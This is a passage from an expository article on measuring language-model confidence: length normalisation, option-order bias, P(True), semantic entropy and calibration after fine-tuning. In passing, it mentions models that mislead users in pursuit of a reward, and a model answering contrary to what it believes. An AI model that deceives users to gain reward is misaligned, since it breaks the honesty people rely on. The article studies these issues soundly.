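Because every extra token lowers a string's probability, ranking by string probability favours short options. The usual remedy is to average the log-probability over the *n* tokens of an answer:

score = (log P(token 1) + … + log P(token *n*)) / *n*

Suppose one answer has two tokens with probability 0.3 each and another has six tokens with probability 0.6 each. The short answer scores higher on the probability of the whole string (0.09 versus 0.047), but the long answer scores higher on the average per token (0.6 versus 0.3).

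Averaging creates the opposite bias, in favour of answers with predictable padding. If a one-token answer has probability 0.2 and is followed by five more tokens with probability 0.95 each, the string probability falls to 0.15, but the score per token rises from 0.2 to 0.73, even though the padding is no evidence that the answer is true. Some software divides by characters or bytes instead, which makes the score independent of how the tokeniser splits words but does not remove this bias.

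Holtzman and colleagues suggest that when averaging works, it does so because it roughly approximates their own correction. Tokenisers tend to produce tokens of roughly equal frequency, so the number of tokens in a string is a rough guide to how improbable it was before the question. Averaging does not always help, however. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, reports that dividing by bytes lowered accuracy for most models in one case where the answers differed slightly in length. Qian and colleagues found that dividing by characters did better in only 55% of comparisons for their 2-billion-parameter models.

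### Letters in place of answers

If the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, the model can answer with one letter. The letters are equally long and have no common synonyms, so both problems largely disappear. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used this format in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* to test calibration in Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, including some written to mislead. Calibration improved with model size and worked examples in the prompt.

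Those models had been trained only to predict text. Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward the answers people prefer. Its letter probabilities were far too extreme, but a temperature of 2.5, which turns a probability of 0.95 between two options into 0.76, largely corrected them on three test sets. The researchers warned that heavier training might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can undo.

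A single letter can still correspond to several tokens, since most tokenisers treat "A" with and without a leading space as different tokens. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) adds up the probabilities of each option's variants before comparing options, so an option with two variants at 0.25 each beats an option with one variant at 0.40. Numeric answers require another precaution, because "1" is also the beginning of "12". The study also records the total probability on all valid options, the same quantity Wiegreffe and colleagues use, to check that the model is following the format.

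Letter probabilities only compare the listed options, so they add up to 1 even if every option is false. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy on MMLU fell sharply and calibration became much worse, because the models chose the new option too rarely. A letter probability of 0.9 is therefore the model's confidence that an option is the best on the list. It can be read as confidence that the option is true only if one of the options is known to be right.

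### The order of the options

Language models often change their answer to a multiple-choice question when the options are reordered, even though the claims in the options stay the same. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, asked each question once for every rotation of its options and counted the questions on which the model's choice changed. On MMLU, it changed for 20% of questions with GPT-4.1 mini, 23% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55% with Llama-3.1-8B. Telling the models to reason first lowered the share for GPT-4.1 mini by 7 percentage points but made no clear difference for Llama.

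Some of these changes might occur even if the order stayed the same, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, measured this for three recent OpenAI models on MMLU. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.7% of its answers when they repeated the same prompt and 1.6% when they reordered the options. The figures were 6.2% and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and 16.8% and 21.0% for GPT-6 Luna. Reordering clearly increased the share of changed answers only for Luna. Order effects have become small in at least some strong models, perhaps partly because these models get nearly everything right. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a test of four commercial models in which position bias was detectable only when accuracy was between about 60% and 95%.

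In 41 open models, Ok and colleagues found that when the options were reordered, the model's choice changed mostly on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. The gap between those two probabilities separated the questions where the choice changed from those where it didn't with a median AUROC of 0.85. Order therefore distorts the probabilities most when the model is unsure, which is when people would most want an accurate measure of its confidence.

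They compared two remedies. One estimates how much the model favours each letter regardless of the option it labels, and divides that preference out. The other asks each question again with the options reversed, and multiplies each option's probabilities from the two orderings. To measure the remaining bias, they put every correct answer under A, then under B and so on, and took the difference between the best and worst accuracy.

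| Remedy | Range of accuracy across letters (points) | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in questions with the same wrong answer in every order (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | – | – |
| Divide out letter preference | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Multiply with reversed order | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| Both | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

Dividing out the preference hardly affected the number of questions whose answers changed. Multiplying reduced that number by about a third, but the answers that became stable were often wrong, so stability is not good evidence that an answer is correct.

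Someone who wants a confidence rather than a ranking should take the square root of each product. Suppose the correct one of two options gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, which are odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 4 to 1, or 0.8, which treats the two results as independent evidence. Taking the square root gives 2 to 1, or 0.67, which cancels a constant preference for the first position without counting the same evidence twice.

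Renaming the options may not reduce position bias. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed models the options from legal questions without the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of four options 9% to 10% of the time, compared with 25% for an even spread, whether the labels were Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits. Rotating the options does help, but it takes more runs. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) cites a test with 20 options in which averaging over all rotations, after dividing out a label preference, cut the share of changed answers from 33% to between 14% and 18%, with 20 runs per question.

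The wording of the question also affects accuracy. Holtzman and colleagues tried 15 prompt templates for judging whether a film review was positive. With their correction, which adjusts only for the wording of the answers, the largest GPT-3 model averaged 74.8% accuracy, but the standard deviation across templates was 14 points.

### Asking whether one answer is true

To measure a model's confidence in one answer by itself, Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". They called the probability of "(A)" P(True). This method reduces a claim of any length and wording to a choice between two tokens. Unlike letter probabilities and pooled probabilities, P(True) can also be close to 1 for several true claims at once.

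The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on answers taken from multiple-choice tests, except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Half of those answers were true, because the researchers paired each correct answer with one random wrong answer. The calibration might not hold if only a tenth of the answers were true. The models were worse at judging answers they had generated themselves. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 0.5. Twenty examples improved the calibration, and showing the model five of its own sampled answers improved its judgments of short answers.

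Scoring each option separately works less well when some options only make sense beside the others. Hanna and Feng had models rate one option at a time from 0 to 100. On MMLU questions with an option such as "all of the above", accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than when the models saw the whole list. On 5% to 21% of all MMLU questions, whether the answer counted as correct depended on how tied ratings were handled.

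Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, turn a similar procedure into a definition of a model's credence. Their *assent probability* is the total probability of every reply that affirms a claim after the prompt "Is it the case that p?", including "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more". A dissent probability covers "no", "never" and the like. The credence is then

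credence(p) = assent(p) / (assent(p) + dissent(p))

If assent has probability 0.48, dissent 0.12 and evasive replies the remaining 0.40, the credence is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.12) = 0.8. The suggested practical version counts only "yes" and "no", which makes the measure nearly the same as P(True) with different labels.

The definition pools all the ways of agreeing, so the value doesn't depend on how the model words its reply. It can still depend on how the question words the claim. "Is it the case that paracetamol is safe with this medicine?" may get a different value from the same question about acetaminophen, which is another name for the same drug. The definition does not settle which value is the credence in the claim, and P(True) has the same weakness.

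Scoring a fixed set of answers doesn't close the truth gap either. The argument about the biased coin also applies to "yes" and "no". If the chance of heads is 0.7, a model rewarded for correct answers should say "yes" every time it is asked "Will this coin land heads?" Hofweber and colleagues describe their credences as revealed belief and do not claim that they match frequencies. That description would be misleading if a model had learned to answer contrary to what it believes. Their definition also doesn't guarantee that the credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, which they treat as a standard of rationality that a model may fail to meet.

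Failing this check measurably worsens a model's score. Suppose a model's credence is 0.7 that the museum opened in 1987 and 0.6 that it did not. The Brier score adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. The model scores 0.45 if the museum did open in 1987 and 0.65 if it didn't. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would score better in both cases, at about 0.41 and 0.61. The 0.55 is the average of the credence in the claim, 0.7, and 1 minus the credence in its negation, 0.4. Asking both questions takes one extra run, exposes the inconsistency and allows a correction that improves the total score. The check won't catch a consistent mistake, because a model that gives a false claim 0.99 and its negation 0.01 passes.

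## Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

An open-ended question has no list of candidate answers to score, so the usual approach is to have the model answer it several times and measure how much the answers disagree. The best-known measure is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues revised it and tested it more widely in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

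### From samples to one number

The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample *n* answers to the same question, each in a fresh run.
2. Group the answers that make the same claim.
3. Give each group a share, so that the shares add up to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of the shares:

semantic entropy = −Σ share × log(share), summed over the groups

There are two ways to calculate each group's share. The weighted version adds up the probabilities of the distinct strings in the group and divides by the total for all groups. The count-only version divides the number of answers in the group by *n*.

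Suppose ten answers to the museum question come out as follows:

| String | Times drawn | String probability | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1978" | 3 | 0.30 | B |
| "1987" | 3 | 0.25 | A |
| "In 1987" | 2 | 0.20 | A |
| "It opened in 1987" | 1 | 0.15 | A |
| "1986" | 1 | 0.10 | C |

Over the five strings, the weighted entropy is again about 1.54 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). After grouping, the shares are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the entropy is 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230, or about 0.90. The count-only version gives the same 0.90, because the groups contain six, three and one of the ten answers.

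Real samples rarely match the probabilities this closely, but McCabe and colleagues found that counting and weighting give nearly identical results on average. Weighting is more robust when a very rare answer is sampled by chance. For example, an answer with probability 0.001 that appears once in ten draws gets a share of 0.1 from counting and almost nothing from weighting. Counting has an advantage for models that reason before they answer, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning in that run.

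Published versions of the weighted formula give different results. McCabe and colleagues sum over all sampled answers, so a program that follows their formula literally adds the 0.30 for "1978" three times, which would lower the entropy in the example from 0.90 to 0.83. The estimator in the 2023 paper averages −log(share) over the groups with equal weight, which gives 1.34.

Farquhar and colleagues also replace each string's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If "It opened in 1987" has five tokens and "1978" has one, their weights become 0.68 and 0.30, although the model is only half as likely to write the first reply as the second. The shares then no longer estimate pooled probabilities. They say that this step has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

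Semantic entropy is also a score for the question, not for any one answer. In the museum example, it is 0.90 whether the software answers 1978 or 1987. Someone who wants a confidence in one claim can instead use that claim's share of the sampled answers, which is 0.30 for 1978 and 0.60 for 1987. The tests of semantic entropy don't show whether such shares match accuracy, because they use AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the questions.

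### The original experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested four models from Meta's OPT family, the largest with 30 billion parameters. They took about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, and CoQA, which supplies a paragraph containing the answer. With the largest model, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.828 on TriviaQA and 0.767 on CoQA. Length-adjusted entropy over ungrouped strings scored 0.802 and 0.753.

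Grouping added less than 0.03, probably because most answers were only a few words long and there were few ways to paraphrase them. Simply counting the groups gave 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, ten samples fell into 3.9 groups on average when the model's main answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

Farquhar and colleagues asked for full sentences instead. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five question sets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and elementary maths. Each test used 400 questions. For each question, they sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to compute the entropy and one at temperature 0.1 as the model's main answer. GPT-4 then compared the main answer with the reference answer.

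| Score | Average AUROC over 30 combinations of model and question set |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with worked examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy over ungrouped strings, adjusted for length | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

Grouping added about 0.10 here, which makes sense because full sentences vary more in wording than short phrases. The count-only version did about as well as the weighted one. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller in stronger models.

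All these models are far weaker than current ones, but semantic entropy has remained useful on short factual questions. In Chejarla's 2026 trivia test, it scored 0.82 with only five samples.

### How many samples

Every extra answer takes another run of the model. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 answers per question on CoQA and found no significant improvement beyond ten. Many later studies also use ten.

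Ten answers may be enough to rank questions by uncertainty but too few to estimate the entropy itself. In the museum example, claim C has probability 0.10, so it will be missing from ten draws 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If the draws give seven answers for A and three for B, the estimated entropy is 0.61, below the true value of 0.90. Some samples give estimates that are too high, but the average estimate is too low. An estimate from ten answers also cannot exceed log 10, or 2.30, however many different claims the model might make.

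McCabe and colleagues measured the error by comparing the count-only entropy from ten answers with the weighted entropy from 100. They used five open models with up to 12 billion parameters. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that often have several correct answers, the mean squared error was between 1.64 and 2.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 1.3 to 1.4 nats. On HotpotQA, where each question has one correct answer, the mean squared error was between 0.09 and 0.68.

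Their correction borrows a method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed from the number they saw only once. If *n* answers fall into *k* groups, and *f* of those groups contain a single answer, then

estimated number of groups = *k* × *n* / (*n* − *f*)

The sample in the table above has three groups, one with a single answer, so the estimate is 3 × 10 / 9, or about 3.3. The correction multiplies each share by *k* divided by this estimate, here 0.9, which leaves some probability for claims that haven't appeared. It then divides each group's term in the entropy by the chance that a group of that size would appear in *n* draws, which gives small groups more weight.

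This estimate raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.06, which is too high because the sample happened to match the true probabilities. With seven answers for A and three for B, no group has only one answer, so the estimated number of groups stays at two and the entropy rises only from 0.61 to 0.62, which is still much too low. To reduce this problem, McCabe and colleagues use the larger of this estimate and a second one based on the entailment classifier's graded probabilities. On BioASQ, their method cut the mean squared error to between 0.69 and 0.83. It makes entropy estimates more accurate on average, but can make an individual estimate worse.

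In the same study, two estimates of the number of groups detected wrong answers better than any version of semantic entropy, so a more accurate estimate of entropy isn't essential for finding errors.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, reduce the number of samples by drawing more for some questions than for others. Their program starts with a broad range of possible shares for the groups and narrows it as answers arrive. It also uses the fact that a claim's total probability is at least the sum of the probabilities of the strings already seen that express it. If the first answer has probability 0.95, all other claims together can have at most 0.05, so even one sample gives useful information about the entropy. The program stops sampling when its estimate is precise enough. To reach the same AUROC, it needed 59% as many samples as Farquhar and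 colleagues' method.

### Which temperature

A higher temperature makes the answers more varied but less accurate. In Kuhn and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy detected errors best at a temperature of 0.5. At 1.5, many answers were nonsensical, and the accuracy of the grouping fell from over 92% to 61%. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, leaving out the least likely tokens, and did not find the method particularly sensitive to such details.

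The choice matters more to someone who wants to use a group's share as a confidence. Temperature acts on tokens, not on claims, so lowering it favours a claim that has one dominant wording over a claim whose probability is spread across several. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that each reply in the museum example is a single token:

| Temperature | Share of claim A (three wordings) | Share of claim B (one wording) |
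|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

At a temperature of 0.2, the model appears to favour 1978, even with perfect grouping and unlimited samples. Grouping cannot remove this wording gap because the temperature has already changed the probabilities that the samples come from. A published share therefore means little unless the temperature is reported with it.

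### Variants that measure something else

Several newer scores measure how similar two answers are instead of deciding whether they match. Kernel language entropy computes an entropy from these similarities, and semantic nearest neighbour entropy combines them without forming groups. This avoids some errors from forcing borderline answers into groups, but the scores measure how widely the answers vary in content and no longer give each claim a share. Depending on the similarity measure, they may also count "1986" and "1987" as near agreement, although at most one can be right.

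*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) keeps the groups but uses a different entropy, −log Σ share². The sum of the squared shares is the chance that two randomly drawn answers make the same claim, which is 0.46 in the museum example. This gives an entropy of 0.78 instead of 0.90, because rare claims count for less.

Other researchers avoid repeated sampling by training a probe to predict whether semantic entropy would be high. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from the model's internal activations, so it needs only one run of the model per question. But because this probe learns to predict disagreement between samples, it shares semantic entropy's main weakness.

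### When the samples agree on a falsehood

Suppose a model has learned the wrong opening date from an old guidebook and answers 1978 every time, in five wordings with probability 0.2 each. The entropy over strings is 1.61, but the semantic entropy is 0. The grouping is correct, yet the model looks completely certain of a false claim. The method detects inconsistency, so it misses falsehoods that the model repeats reliably. Reasoning errors can have the same effect. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small model's sampled answers to a maths question agree on a wrong result.

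In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each question from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, they sampled 15 answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called a model's wrong main answer a self-consistent error if all 15 sampled answers had the same meaning as it. Then they measured how well several scores separated each kind of error from correct answers.

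| Score | AUROC on errors that varied | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy did worse on the second set of errors partly because Tan and colleagues selected those errors for having no disagreement between samples. The other scores also did worse on them, which is more informative because those scores don't depend on comparing samples. A model also tends to assign a high probability to a falsehood it repeats every time, and to judge it true.

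Tan and colleagues also counted errors in nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about the same number of self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

### The Confidence Manifold test

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, February 2026) compared semantic entropy with probes on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, while the probes scored 0.77 to 0.92. In a separate comparison of four models, semantic entropy scored 0.55 to 0.60 and the probes scored 0.80 to 0.94.

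Cho and colleagues drew only five answers per question, at a temperature of 0.7. This probably makes semantic entropy look somewhat worse than it is. If a model gives a rival answer 10% of the time, five draws will miss it 59% of the time, compared with 35% for ten draws. The lower temperature also makes rival answers rarer. Questions on which all five answers agree get a score of zero, and these ties push the AUROC towards 0.5.

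But the small sample is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Chejarla also used five samples and scored 0.82 on trivia, though with other models. The entropies in Cho and colleagues' test were also very low, averaging 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones. By comparison, one differing answer out of five gives an entropy of 0.50 when computed from counts alone. The models mostly repeated one claim whether it was right or wrong, and further samples would mostly have repeated it too. A rerun with ten or more answers at temperature 1 would show how much the settings contributed.

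The comparison also favoured the probes because the researchers trained them on TruthfulQA answers labelled correct or incorrect and tested them on the dataset's own answers, whereas semantic entropy uses no labels and depends on what the model itself writes. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA did poorly on three other question sets, with average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 across eight models, so they are not a ready replacement for semantic entropy.

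The weakness seems to be specific to questions that invite misconceptions. For one 7-billion-parameter model, P(True) scored 0.48 on TruthfulQA but 0.93 to 0.95 on three standard datasets, where a method that reads the model's activations scored 0.91 to 0.97. These scores are only indirect evidence that the same is true of semantic entropy. Cho and colleagues also trained probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, but the probes failed to separate right answers from wrong ones.

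### What the method was meant to detect

Defenders of semantic entropy can reply that it was not designed to find the errors TruthfulQA tests for. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude cases where a model is consistently wrong because it learned a misconception, makes systematic reasoning errors or misleads the user in pursuit of a reward. They also say the method "does not guarantee factuality".

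This is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't help someone reading a low score, who can't tell from the score alone whether the sampled answers agree because the model learned the correct answer or because it learned a falsehood. High semantic entropy on a clear question with one correct answer is good evidence that the model's answer is unreliable, but low entropy is much weaker evidence that the answer is true.

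How much this matters depends on how many errors are arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues argue that arbitrary errors are one of the main kinds, because semantic entropy did better in their tests than methods that can also detect other kinds. But their evidence comes from models released in 2023, and Tan and colleagues' counts suggest that the share of arbitrary errors falls as models improve. Suppose an older model makes 20 arbitrary and 10 self-consistent errors per 100 questions, and a newer one makes 5 and 10. A method that perfectly detected disagreement between answers would catch two thirds of the older model's errors but only a third of the newer one's.

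Taking more samples from the same model will not expose errors it makes consistently, but sampling another model may. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. If two models disagree on a clear factual question, at least one of them is wrong, though the disagreement doesn't show which. Two models can also agree on a wrong answer because both learned the same misconception.

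## When pooled probabilities match accuracy

Sampling a model repeatedly estimates how often it makes a claim, which need not equal the chance that the claim is right. For example, an answer that appears in seven of ten runs may not have a 70% chance of being right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that the two figures do agree for most base models, which are models trained only to predict text, as long as the model answers without reasoning first. The figures often differ after further training, or when the model reasons before it answers.

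### Calibration relative to a grouping

Nakkiran and colleagues begin with a *collapsing function*, B, which takes a question and a string and returns the group that the string belongs to. It is a grouping rule written as a function. The *semantic confidence* is the pooled probability of the largest group, and the answer counts as correct if that group contains the reference answer. In the museum example, the semantic confidence is 0.60, for 1987. A model is calibrated relative to B on a set of questions if, for every value of p,

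P(the leading group is correct | its pooled probability is p) = p

The definition works for any grouping. If B returns the letter chosen in a multiple-choice test, the definition describes the calibration of letter probabilities. A model can be calibrated for one grouping and not for another, so a published result applies only to the grouping rule used to get it.

The definition also covers only the leading group. If a model is calibrated in this sense, 0.60 is a fair estimate of the chance that the museum opened in 1987, but the 0.30 for 1978 may still be wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues think calibration of the whole distribution is too much to expect, because there are too many possible corrections for a model to learn them all.

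### Why predicting text could produce calibration

Training on text minimises a loss, the average of −log(probability) that the model gives to the text that actually follows. Suppose that on many questions the leading group has a pooled probability of 0.70, but the text gives that answer only 60% of the time. We could multiply the probability of every string in the leading group by 6/7 and of every other string by 4/3. The totals become 0.60 and 0.40, and the wordings within each group keep their relative probabilities. The loss falls by

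0.6 × log(6/7) + 0.4 × log(4/3) ≈ 0.023 per question

This correction doesn't require knowing which answers are right. It depends only on the pooled probability of the leading group. The argument that base models should be calibrated has three steps:

1. *Miscalibration means that a reweighting would help.* Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated relative to B exactly when no reweighting of this kind lowers its loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which a nearly calibrated model has little to gain.
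2. *Training removes easy gains.* If the model could easily learn a reweighting that lowers the loss, training should already have found it. This is an assumption. Earlier work proved a related result for neural networks in general, but not for language models as companies train them.
3. *The reweighting is easy if the model can predict its own answers.* A model writes one token at a time, so it has to start the correction at the first token. Suppose half of the answers that start with "The" end up in the leading group. The probability of "The" then has to rise by a factor of about 1.10, the average of 6/7 and 4/3. Working this out requires knowing, before the answer exists, how likely it is to land in the leading group. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with this information at every position needs only a small extra circuit to make the correction. They do not prove that training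 would find the circuit.

Together, these steps lead to the conjecture that a base model will be calibrated on questions like those in its training data if it can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be spread over the groups. It doesn't have to be able to identify the correct answer.

In this argument, an answer is "correct" if it agrees with the text that follows the question, so the conjecture is about truth only where that text is reliable. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, for example, whose questions invite misconceptions.

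### Base models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two general-knowledge question sets, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, and two mathematics sets, GSM8K (school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition problems). They asked the models for a short answer, a full sentence or, in mathematics, a chain of thought (written reasoning followed by an answer). For each question, they put five worked examples in the prompt and drew 50 answers at temperature 1. Combining models, question sets and answer styles gave more than 650 evaluations.

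| Model | Short answer or full sentence | Chain of thought, in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly always well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Trained further to follow instructions | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Base models were about as well calibrated in full sentences as in short answers, although sentences vary far more in wording. This suggests that pooling largely removed the effect of wording. Among base models that answered directly, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, and even most models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. A weak model can be calibrated if it gives conflicting answers to the questions it often gets wrong. By contrast, Kadavath and colleagues found that the calibration of letter probabilities improved with model size.

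Repeating the test with fewer draws should make the shares come out too high. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. The more common answer will have an average share of 0.62 with ten draws and 0.56 with 50, because the test uses the share of whichever answer happens to be ahead. With ten draws, a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident by 12 percentage points on such questions.

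### What further training changes

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence that further training harms calibration, in a pair of plots. On part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the probabilities that the base model gave to the letters A to D closely matched accuracy. They matched much less closely after the model was trained to follow instructions and satisfy human raters. The plots cover only single tokens that stand for listed options, so they don't show what happened to the pooled probabilities of open-ended answers.

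Newer models show the same effect on letters. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the tuned ones. It rose to 0.22 when the prompt used the chat format, which marks the user and assistant turns, so tuning caused most of the increase. The effect varied widely between models. With tuning and the chat format together, the gap rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the largest Llama model and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma model.

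Nakkiran and colleagues compared the calibration of pooled probabilities in three versions of Mistral-7B. The first was the base model, and the second was trained further on example answers, using the same loss as for ordinary text. The third also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred response in each pair. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since only DPO departs from the loss that rewards accurate probabilities. However, the comparison covers only one family of small models, and other training on example answers might harm calibration more.

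Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, used reinforcement learning to train three models on questions from HotpotQA, rewarding only correct answers. Across four question sets, the average calibration error hardly changed, going from 0.173 to 0.186 for Llama, from 0.259 to 0.258 for Qwen and from 0.201 to 0.206 for Mistral. This training might also be expected to damage calibration, because it doesn't discourage a model from giving the same wrong answer every time. But at least the Llama model had already been tuned to follow instructions, which may have damaged its calibration earlier.

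Yu and colleagues then added a second reward, which favours correct answers that agree with the model's other answers to the same question, and wrong answers that disagree with them. The average errors fell to 0.108, 0.111 and 0.130. The confidence score behind these figures is *e* raised to the power of minus the semantic entropy, not the share of the leading answer. In the museum example, the score is 0.41 and the leading share is 0.60. The score never exceeds the leading share, so a model could be calibrated on one and overconfident on the other.

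Tuning can also do damage that no later correction can repair. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found that many tuned models, though not Mistral's, put almost all their probability on one letter for nearly every question. Rescaling can't separate right answers from wrong ones if both get 0.99. Among models that reason before answering, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral had the same problem, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 largely avoided it. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but the developers have not published enough detail to check.

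### When the model reasons first

The theory requires a model to predict the spread of its answers from the question alone. A model that solves a problem by working through it usually can't do this, because the reasoning determines the answer. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration after a chain of thought, but doesn't rule it out.

Scattered wrong answers can explain why base models became underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 runs reach the right answer to a word problem, and the other 20 make different mistakes and end at different wrong answers. The leading answer has a share of 0.60. If the leading answer is right on nearly every question of this kind, as Nakkiran and colleagues found on GSM8K, 0.60 is far too low as a confidence in that answer. It is still a good estimate of how often a single run succeeds, so the right confidence depends on whether the software returns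 the most common answer or the answer from one run.

To test the conjecture more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to a fixed model. The adapter saw only the question and had to produce the final answers the model would give, right or wrong, in the same proportions. They did this for five Qwen2.5 base models and three answer styles on GSM8K, and measured how far each adapter's distribution was from the model's own. The model was poorly calibrated in the cases where the adapter failed, which were the chains of thought and the full-sentence answers of the smallest model.

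The test needs no correct answers, so a user could in principle run it on unlabelled questions. But 15 settings from one model family and one question set are modest evidence. Most of the badly calibrated settings use chains of thought, so any other difference between those settings and the rest could produce the same correlation. The small model's sentences are more informative because they involved no reasoning.

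Results from 2026 conflict on whether tuned reasoning models are calibrated. Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 responses on seven sets of science and mathematics questions, with ten runs per prompt. The share of runs that reached the same conclusion matched accuracy well for both instruction-tuned and reasoning models, even when the responses were thousands of tokens long. They describe this as extending Nakkiran and colleagues' finding to harder problems, but it goes beyond what the theory predicts. They didn't test base models in this part of the study.

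Part of the difference may come from the task. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues presented each option separately and had the model decide whether it was correct. With four options, "incorrect" is the right verdict three times in four, and each run can give only one of two verdicts. This doesn't explain everything, because Müller and colleagues also used open numerical problems from GSM8K, where Nakkiran and colleagues had found tuned models underconfident. The two studies also used different models and different numbers of runs, and neither shows which difference matters.

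Matta and colleagues got a much less favourable result for Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking on SimpleQA. With 16 runs per question, the share of matching answers had a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.251, meaning that confidence typically differed from accuracy by about 25 percentage points. This was still the lowest error of the three scores they tried, compared with 0.700 for P(True) and 0.778 for stated confidence. The share of matching answers also ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.825. They sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which tends to raise the share of the most common answer. SimpleQA also tests obscure facts, which reasoning may do little to recover.

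They object more generally to reading shares as credences, because this assumes what they call *sampling faithfulness*, that the spread of a model's answers is the same as its credences. To test this, they asked two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born, and then asked the second step alone with the director's name supplied. They argue that the model's confidence should not fall, because the second question is easier, but it fell on 31% of questions.

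This figure probably overstates the incoherence. Suppose a model is confident that the director was Rossi and that Rossi was born in Rome, but the director was actually Bianchi. The model can be confident in its answer to the full question and unsure where Bianchi was born without contradicting itself, because it is wrong about the first step. Chance differences between two sets of 16 runs also add apparent violations. A fairer test would include only questions where the model gets the first step right.

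### Calibrated models that produce falsehoods

A calibrated model can still be wrong often. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove that under certain conditions a calibrated model must often hallucinate, meaning that it produces plausible but false statements. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts that a model can't infer from any rule or pattern, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday.

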